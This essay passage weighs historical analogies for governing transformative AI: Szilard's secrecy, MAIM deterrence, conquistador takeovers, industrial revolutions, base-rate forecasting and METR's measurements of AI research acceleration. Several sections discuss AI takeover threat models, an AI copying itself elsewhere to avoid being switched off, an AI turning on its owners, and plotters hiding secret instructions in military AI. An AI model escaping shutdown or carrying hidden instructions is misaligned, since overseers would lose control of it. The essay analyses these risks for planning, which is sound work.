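The bomb project is also a warning about races. American and British scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale effort. The Allies could have spied more on the German programme, and Ord is surprised by how little they did. A government that believes it is in an AI race could make the same mistake, especially if it hears about its rival mainly from people who want more money for the race.

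### Szilard's warnings

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and people worried about AI have cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. The researcher Katja Grace investigated whether that is true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published her study and summarised the results in *New report* (2015).

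Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, but he had much less success in controlling what happened next. He persuaded several physicists to withhold sensitive results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published in 1939, after which several governments started nuclear programmes. Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme, but it was far behind for other reasons. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt that year. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Ord gives more credit to Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, who flew to America and discovered that the committee's head had filed away the British programme's report without showing it to the scientists.

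Grace chose Szilard because others had presented him as a success, so the modest result is stronger evidence than it would be if he had been picked as a failure. His experience also shows why voluntary secrecy is fragile. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping quiet, and decide independently, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. AI researchers have a strong tradition of publishing, and far more groups work on AI than worked on fission in 1939. But companies that want to protect a commercial lead have reasons to keep quiet that Joliot-Curie didn't have.

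### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a strategy modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could retaliate after a surprise attack. As Hatz explains, MAIM applies this logic to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. If each great power can disable the other's data centres, by cyberattack or bombing, neither should expect to win dominance by racing ahead alone, because the other would wreck the project before it was finished.

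The main objection is that nuclear deterrence only had to stop states from using a weapon, whereas MAIM has to stop them from building one. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but there may be no clear moment when an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. The rival has to notice that the project is close to success, decide in time and do enough damage. If it has a 70% chance of noticing in time and a 70% chance of succeeding when it strikes, it will stop the project only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%). A government that expected lasting dominance might accept those odds. A rival that feared noticing too late would be tempted to strike early, on weak evidence.

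The period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, is a closer parallel to transformative AI than mutual assured destruction is. Several generals and journalists, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a public tired of war. American officials would also have found it hard to time an attack, because the Soviet test took most of them by surprise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

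Other states did attack nuclear projects, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. These attacks make the threat behind MAIM more believable, but they also show that the risk of attack did not stop Iraq or Syria from building reactors. As with avoided wars, successful threats would leave little trace, so we can't tell how often threats work.

Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Under MAIM, each side would have to keep to a limit even though each step past it might bring an advantage. Supporters can reply that the largest data centres are few, visible and hard to defend, so a government doesn't need to be certain of an attack to fear losing one. That reply would be weaker if developers spread their computers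 over many sites or learned to train powerful systems with fewer chips.

### Conquest by small forces

Some writers who fear that AI systems could seize power draw on much older cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used three conquests to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes take over a large part of the world.

| Conquest | European soldiers | Other advantages |
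|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Aztec empire, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | 80,000–200,000 local allies; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, Inca empire, from 1532 | 168 at first | A civil war, an epidemic and allied Inca generals |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, ports around the Indian Ocean, by 1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Local allies; better ships |

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the conquests, since Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo gives much of the credit to strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned by experience. Pizarro took an emperor hostage, as Cortés had, and the Portuguese had been capturing African ports for over a century. By analogy, an AI system could advise one group in a conflict with others and gradually become the real ruler. It might not need miraculous weapons or more power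 than everyone else combined.

Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". Three real conquests can establish that, and they are good evidence against the view that the side with more resources always wins, but they can't show how likely an AI takeover is.

The conquests are less astonishing once local allies are counted. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been roughly equal in size. Kokotajlo agrees that allies were crucial and treats winning them over as part of the conquerors' skill. Many historians put more weight on the allies' own aims, and describe the war largely as a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects that the Spanish joined and later exploited. If the conquerors' cunning decided the war, the main danger with AI is a very clever system, but if hatred of Aztec rule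 decided it, the main danger is a divided society in which one side will accept help from anyone.

Readers of the essay objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had arrived, that it killed his allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading several histories had not changed his overall opinion. His reply about disease is good but incomplete. Smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor months before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the old Inca emperor and so led to the civil war that gave Pizarro his chance. That leaves only Afonso as an example of success without the help of disease, and he wanted to hold ports rather than rule an empire.

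The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo denies picking only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and that there was only one Indian Ocean. He found Afonso after predicting from the other two cases that a third such conqueror must have existed at about that time. This was a real prediction, but searching for another success can't show how many attempts failed. Several did. In 1517 Maya warriors killed about half of the first large Spanish expedition to Yucatán. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survivors eventually reached Mexico. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. A fair list would also include countries that faced better-armed outsiders and kept their independence, as Japan did after American warships arrived in 1853.

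AI also differs from the conquerors in ways that could make a takeover harder or easier. The Spanish carried their own weapons and could live off the land, whereas an AI system runs on computers that people own and can switch off, at least until it controls those computers or copies itself elsewhere. It would also have no experience of conquest, although Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for that. But an AI system could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for, while Cortés had no way to copy his soldiers.

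### Steam, electricity and computers

AI may change the balance of power mostly through ordinary work, without a decisive weapon or seizure of control. The proceedings of a 2024 workshop, published by RAND (2025), suggest that AI's effects could rival those of metallurgy, the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are all general-purpose technologies used in many industries.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how new technologies affected the great powers in three industrial revolutions. Contrary to a common view, he argues that a country's rise depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology widely through its economy than on inventing new technologies and dominating the most advanced industries. In his account, that spread depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

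In the first industrial revolution, Britain's advantage was its many mechanics, who could build machines and adapt them to new uses. In the second, in the late nineteenth century, German chemists led the world, but the United States spread machine tools and mass production more widely and became the leading economic power. In the third, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many people in the 1980s expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because Americans used computers across more of their economy.

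Including Japan strengthens the argument, because the expected change of leadership didn't happen there. But the argument draws on only three revolutions and a handful of countries, so other explanations are possible. The United States had a larger population and more natural resources than Germany, and might well have become the bigger economy even with fewer engineers.

The pattern also comes from technologies that spread slowly. American electricity companies opened their first power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factory power in 1900 and about half in 1920. Rivals had decades to copy an invention and train people to use it. If AI systems could do much of the engineering needed to adapt AI to each industry, a shortage of engineers would hold countries back less. And if AI made research much faster, the country that made an advance might increase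 its lead before others caught up. Ding's account could then be correct about the past but a poor guide to who gains from AI.

### Comparing several technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, because relying on only one technology risks mistaking its peculiarities for general rules. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and because the technologies differ from each other.

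Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. If it is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, an international system like the one for nuclear technology may be suitable. If it is dangerous but widely accessible, genetic engineering may be a better model. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. Low-risk AI may need only the looser arrangements that govern the internet. Vermeer advises caution about using the rules for encryption as a model. The American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s, although people could easily copy the software.

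This approach is more useful than asking whether AI is like a nuclear weapon, because planners learn which features to look for. But each model is still based on one technology. Nuclear weapons are dangerous, expensive and physical, so planners can't learn from their history whether international control would work for something with only two of those features.

AI can also change category after it is built. A developer may need an enormous data centre to train a model, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on far less equipment. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium, because few companies can make the chips. The comparison is limited because chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and leaked weights spread more easily than any nuclear material.

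The nuclear system's success is also hard to measure. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had it, and South Africa gave it up. Vermeer reasonably counts this as a success for governance. Treaties and inspections probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies, and Kennedy's forecast may have been too high. Planners who want to copy the treaties for AI would need to know how much the treaties on their own did to limit the spread of the bomb.

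RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against simple analogies and places AI in a longer history of international regulation. Governments founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865, and later technologies, from civil aviation to stem cells, also led to calls for new rules. This history gives researchers more cases, but many are easier to regulate than AI. Countries joined the telegraph union because common standards let them send messages to each other, whereas a limit on powerful AI would require governments to give up something they want.

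*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategy documents and sets out six archetypal strategies for the United States, along with "no-regret" steps that a fuller strategy could build on. The archetypes can help a government notice options it has overlooked, but they are not evidence of which strategy works.

### How well AI fits each case

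| Past case | Lesson drawn | What the lesson depends on | Does this hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rivals reject controls that preserve one side's lead | Rivals who would accept a fairer plan | Unknown, and Stalin probably would not have |
| Nuclear spying, 1941–45 | Secrets leak, so safety work can't wait | A lead made up of things that spies can copy | Yes for model weights, only partly for training methods |
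| Szilard, 1933–39 | Foreseeing a danger is easier than controlling it | Many independent teams that are free to publish | Yes for open research, less so inside companies |
| Nuclear deterrence | Mutual vulnerability could prevent a race to superintelligence | Clear warning and a reliable response | Partly: large data centres are visible, but progress inside them is not |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Control scarce physical inputs | Materials that inspectors can find and count | Partly: few companies make the best chips, but anyone can copy leaked weights |
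| Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso | A small advantage can be enough to take over | Divided opponents, and an attacker they can't easily disable | Societies are divided, but people can still switch off the computers |
| Three industrial revolutions | Wide use matters more than invention | Slow spread that relies on trained people | Less so if AI systems do the adapting themselves |
| Genetic engineering, 1970s | Scientists can agree on limits | A research community with shared norms | Only weakly, because companies and governments compete |

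## How far does the lack of comparable cases weaken planning for transformative AI?

Some people argue that planners can learn little from the past because nothing like transformative AI has happened before. The argument has three steps:

1. A pattern from past cases holds in a new case only if the same causes are at work in both.
2. Transformative AI would change some of the causes that produced past wars, races and treaties.
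3. So the frequency of an outcome in the past is a poor guide to its frequency once transformative AI exists.

The first step is hard to dispute, and Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula also relies on it. But the conclusion follows only if AI changes the causes behind a particular pattern. A finding about overstretched supply lines could carry over to an army of robots, which would still need fuel and spare parts, while a finding about exhausted soldiers might not. Proponents of the argument must therefore show which causes would change. They usually argue that AI systems might make and carry out their own plans, improve their successors, develop faster than institutions can learn, and cause disasters that nobody survives to record.

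### Systems that plan and act

People decided how to use every earlier weapon. If AI systems run operations or pursue their own aims, patterns that depend on human feelings may no longer hold. Nonviolent campaigns have sometimes succeeded because police disobeyed orders, as in Serbia in 2000. A government whose police were obedient machines would have less to fear from a crowd, even if many campaigns had succeeded against human police.

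Giving power to an agent with its own aims is much older than AI. In 1447 the new republic of Milan hired the mercenary Francesco Sforza to fight Venice. He changed sides, besieged Milan and became its duke in 1450. By Clausewitz's standard, the case proves that an employer can lose control of a powerful agent, but it doesn't show how often AI systems would turn on their owners. Milan's leaders could guess what would tempt Sforza, because he wanted what other mercenaries wanted. Developers can't infer an AI system's aims so easily, but they can test the same system in thousands of invented situations before they trust it, which Milan could not do with Sforza.

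### Systems that improve their successors

Unlike atomic bombs, AI systems already help researchers improve the technology itself. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from the evaluation group METR, notes that in some economic models, if AI agents automate this research, many years of progress at the current rate are compressed into months.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much each generation of AI speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose a new generation now takes 12 months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the work stays equally hard, the following generations take 8 months, then 5.3, then 3.6, and even an endless series of generations would fit within three years. If each generation also requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, every generation takes 12 months.

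Many historical patterns depend on rivals having time to catch up. In the accelerating example, a company six months ahead of its rival leads by at most one generation during the first two years. By month 34 it has finished seven generations and the rival three. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb, and the industrial powers Jeffrey Ding studied had decades to copy each other. Neither case helps a planner much if a six-month lead can grow this way.

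Feedback of this kind has partial precedents. Engineers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design chips, but people and factories limited the pace. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI has broken with the past. Two apply here: whether AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, and whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress. AI research could pass the first test and still be limited by the resources in the second.

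### Faster than institutions learn

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. By the time the law came into force in August 2024, legislators had added rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered. If a law takes three years to write and companies replace their best models every year, the law will apply to systems three generations newer than the ones legislators studied at the start.

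Governments can learn faster after a frightening crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten, although they had been discussing a ban for years. The objection that governments learn too slowly is therefore weaker for historical lessons about crises than for lessons about routine regulation. But it becomes serious if the first crisis does irreversible damage.

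Another of Makrehchi's tests is whether labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Makrehchi argues that history has no true examples of the second outcome. Writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of plants, animals and diseases after 1492, the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet all brought great change, but societies eventually absorbed them into new institutions.

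### Disasters that leave no record

That list comes from the societies that survived. The events that followed 1492 ended the Aztec and Inca states within decades. No such list could include an event that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. Survivors looking back will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was large or small.

A long record of survival can be evidence of safety, although some philosophers conclude that it never is. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he would be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, used humanity's 200,000 years of survival to argue that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is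 almost certainly below one in 14,000.

The record for modern AI is far too short to estimate the risk of catastrophe. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe. By the rule used earlier for nuclear weapons, that rules out only a constant annual risk above 53%. The risk has also probably not been constant, because the systems of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026. Past frequencies are close to useless for estimating the chance of the worst outcomes. The difficulty is much smaller for disasters that leave survivors, because investigators can study those disasters.

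### The case for familiar causes

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known reply to the whole argument. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how to treat it.

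The prediction depends on separating stages that move at different speeds. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products engineers build with it, such as an AI code editor. People then have to adopt the products and change how they work. A new model can appear in a few months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in the most consequential fields lags decades behind because organisations and regulators change slowly.

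The lag can be sensible, as a case from American hospitals shows. The medical software company Epic sold them a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in Epic's own tests, but when researchers checked it at a university hospital, it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases and sent doctors many false alarms. A hospital with that experience will test the next program for longer, even if it performs well on a benchmark.

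If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the argument from missing precedents is much weaker. AI systems would act only where organisations had let them, better research methods would take years to reach practical use, and institutions would have time to learn. Planners would also have many relevant cases, because societies have adopted dozens of important technologies. Self-driving cars fit this account well. The company Cruise expanded quickly, lost its California permits after an accident in 2023 and closed its taxi service the next year, while the more cautious Waymo kept growing.

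*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but says it doesn't follow that AI belongs with past technologies. This is a good objection, because both sides expect a gradual start, so observing one wouldn't show which is right. But Narayanan and Kapoor also propose a mechanism for gradual change, the caution of hospitals, courts and regulators, which can be tested separately. This caution should be weakest where the people who build a system can also use it without asking anyone's permission. AI companies are in this position when they use their own models for research, as are armies at war, to a lesser degree.

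A second reply is that even if the technology is new, states still fear each other and companies still want to be first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses AI competition with the same game theory that scholars apply to arms races, overfishing and bank runs. Suppose two companies each gain 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and its rival gets nothing. Each company gains more by racing, whatever its rival does, but both gain more if they both hold back than if they both race.

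Rivals in this position can sometimes cooperate if they expect to meet again. Each can threaten to race forever once the other breaks the agreement. A company that cheats then gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is worthwhile if the company values each year at least half as much as the one before. But if one year's lead brought permanent dominance, the cheated company couldn't carry out its threat, and the agreement would collapse. The theory applies to AI as well as it does to missiles, but planners don't know how large the winner's advantage would be, and they can't learn it from past cases.

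Dasdan also compares AI with the successful agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and rates AI as less favourable for cooperation on most of eight dimensions. Like Paul's scores for asymmetric wars, these ratings are one person's qualitative judgements. They are still useful for answering the claim that the same rivals will produce the same outcome, because the same rivals controlled some weapons and failed to control others.

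### Which past cases does AI belong with?

People who accept that AI has some precedents still disagree about which ones. In *Economics of the Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) used two earlier accelerations in economic growth, the shifts to farming and to industry. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and industry made it 60 times as fast again. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months.

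Two ratios are little to extrapolate from, and Hanson offered the result as a suggestion. In a debate that year with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he drew a different lesson from the same cases. No single village or factory took over the world during the earlier transitions, so Hanson thought it unlikely that one AI project would suddenly outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky preferred the evolution of human intelligence as a precedent. Fairly small changes to a primate brain produced a species that came to dominate the others, and chimpanzees never caught up.

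In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) complained that anyone can choose a reference class that gives the answer they want and then refuse to discuss anything else. People call this "reference class tennis". On this view, base rates work well for students estimating when they will finish an essay, because the next essay comes from much the same process as the last one, but work badly when people disagree about whether the process is the same.

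The complaint applies to Yudkowsky's precedent as much as to Hanson's. Human intelligence evolved once, with no engineers watching and no rivals copying the design. The precedent's value is in suggesting mechanisms. For example, we can ask whether an AI project could keep its improvements to itself, as humans in effect kept theirs from chimpanzees. The same question applies to Hanson's cases, since farmers and manufacturers could not hide their methods for long.

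A simple calculation shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference class. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for events with little or no record. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the chance of success in the next trial at (s + 1) / (n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, then after n years with no success, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1).

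Suppose "success" means AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. Researchers might count their attempts from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, or from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and deep learning began to grow rapidly. The lower half of the table uses a correction explained below.

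| Rule and starting year | Years without success by 2026 | Chance in the next 10 years | Chance in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, from 1956 | 70 | 12% | 41% |
| Laplace, from 2012 | 14 | 40% | 77% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, from 1956 | 70 | 2.6% | 12% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, from 2012 | 14 | 3.1% | 14% |

Laplace's rule gives a chance of success in the next decade more than three times as high if the count begins in 2012 rather than 1956. It also implies that anyone starting in 1956 should have seen a 50% chance of success that same year, which is absurd.

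*Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (Davidson 2021) fixed this by choosing a more plausible chance for the first year, with 1 in 300 as a central value. The starting date then hardly matters, but the first-year chance matters a great deal. With a 1956 start, raising it from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 raises the chance for the next ten years from 2.6% to 5.6%. Davidson chose the value by looking at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build and famous mathematical conjectures, so the estimate still depends on the choice of class, now through the first-year chance.

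The estimate also depends on the unit of effort. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was about 4% when he counted calendar years, about 8% when he counted the work of researchers, whose numbers had grown quickly, and about 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He based this range only on how long and how hard people had tried, and deliberately left out evidence about how close AI had already come. It was therefore a starting point, and by late 2026 it omitted most of the evidence.

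Even the rate within a class can change. When Davidson wrote, many of the conjectures were still open, and human mathematicians had settled the rest. AI systems began settling long-standing problems in 2026, so the old rate is now a poor guide even within mathematics.

### What forecasters missed

AI forecasts test past rates more directly, because some can now be checked against what happened. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) about threats to humanity this century. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert at 3%.

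Nobody can check those numbers yet, but participants also forecast several results for 2025. The institute's follow-up that year compared those forecasts with the actual results.

| Result achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
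| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for the best school mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach the gold-medal standard in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both did so in July 2025.

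These misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, since improvement in language models is behind all of them. The most likely explanation is that the forecasters extrapolated from the slower years before 2022. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the misses, because the same forecasters expected too much progress on climate technologies such as cheap hydrogen. People who reasoned from mechanisms did somewhat better on the Olympiad question. Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold by 2025 at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected smoother progress, had put it at 8%, though both still thought it unlikely.

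The follow-up found no sign that people who predicted the near future more accurately held a particular view of extinction risk, so it does not narrow the gap between the 0.38% and 3% estimates. Underestimating progress makes a low forecast of the risk somewhat less credible, but a forecaster could have been wrong about test scores and still be right that societies would keep capable systems under control.

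AI progress continued to outpace forecasts in 2026. Many forecasters used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* describes how Cotra, a researcher at METR, revised her predictions after only a month because software agents had improved faster than expected. The horizon had doubled every 212 days on average between 2019 and 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

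Forecasts of AI's effects on society have often erred in the other direction. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Programs became very good at reading many kinds of scan, yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Much of a radiologist's job is work other than reading scans, and hospitals, insurers and regulators still wanted a doctor to take responsibility.

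A METR experiment in early 2025 found a similar gap on a small scale. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but the programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. Those tools are now far out of date, so the result is no guide to the effect of AI in late 2026. It does show that experts who knew what the models could do still misjudged how they would affect the work.

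A few famous mistakes can't establish that forecasters always underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its effects. Few people foresaw how quickly the public would take up ChatGPT, for instance, so people sometimes underestimate the effects too. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly panel that asks more than 300 experts about both capabilities and effects. In its first results, the median forecast was that generative AI would assist with about 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with about 4% in 2024. Comparing such forecasts with outcomes could eventually show whether forecasters err differently about capabilities and effects.

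The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capability does not translate quickly or predictably into social change, so the history of slow adoption remains useful for questions about jobs or hospitals. But the evidence also supports their critics, because past rates of progress have been a poor guide to what models will be able to do, and some dangers, such as a cyberattack, need only one capable user.

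### How quickly lessons age

Slow adoption should matter least in AI research. Outsiders got their first detailed look at that field in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine internal data on training, test scores and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

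METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

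Suppose a lesson about AI stays useful until models have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The table shows how long that takes under several of METR's estimates.

| Speed-up | Where the estimate comes from | Life of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 22 months |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers included | 17 months |
| 1.9 times | Main estimate | 13 months |
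| 2.9 times | Highest of the alternative analyses | 8 months |

The spread is wide, and the central figure is for well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can easily mark the answer. Progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it. Much of this evidence, it adds, had several plausible interpretations.

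Cotra (2026), who did not work on the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the assessment implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so to double the overall pace, AI would have to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

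The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the estimate of four to nine would fall to about three to five. Staff reports of their own speed are also doubtful evidence, because the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment wrongly believed AI was making them faster.

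Even some people who follow the subject closely had not expected so much acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and that one well-informed forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the acceleration but was surprised that others were.

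Companies' official assessments go out of date quickly too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In early November, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently meet" a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration. Within days, it announced in an amended filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

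Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

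The two statements from Google can both be true. AI can speed up coding a great deal without speeding up the whole process much, if researchers then wait for experiments to finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes coding agents that accelerate research but perform unevenly. Anthropic may be further along, or the companies may be measuring different things. METR's lower figure of 1.4 times for all developers is consistent with either explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is getting harder, so later assessments may not show which explanation is right.

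Planners therefore can't assume that everything they know about AI will go out of date at the same rate. A finding about which tasks a model can do may be outdated within a year. A finding about why governments refuse foreign inspectors is likely to last longer because it depends on what governments fear, and faster research at an AI company does little to change those fears while people still run the governments.

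## What can planners use when history offers no close case?

Planners who have no close precedent for transformative AI can break their question into parts that do have precedents, or run a wargame. They can also choose a plan that would do tolerably well in many futures, and collect evidence as the technology develops. These methods can improve a decision, though none of them produces a base rate.

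### Splitting the question into parts

In the early 1970s, American regulators wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to melt down, but too few had melted down to estimate the risk from past cases. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used decomposition, splitting the question into parts that were easier to answer. The team listed the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core, looked up how often each kind of pump, valve and generator failed, and combined the figures. In its 1975 report, the team estimated about one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

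The estimate was weakest in how it combined the failure chances of separate parts. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that engineers had expected to back each other up. At Fukushima in 2011, one earthquake cut off the outside power supply and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. By the end of that year, the cores of five large power reactors had melted in about 14,500 years of operation worldwide, or one every 2,900 years. The comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied only American designs, but fires and floods that break several parts at once are a well-known reason such estimates come out too low.

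Planners would have the same difficulty if they asked whether plotters could seize a government by hiding secret instructions in its military AI systems. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded, and software testers have long experience of looking for hidden code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers miss the instructions half the time and soldiers go along with the plotters half the time. If the two are independent, the plot gets past both safeguards 25% of the time. But if AI systems have replaced the soldiers, nobody can refuse once the testers have missed the instructions, and the figure rises to 50%. Even perfect records of how often each safeguard fails on its own would be consistent with anything from 0 to 50%.

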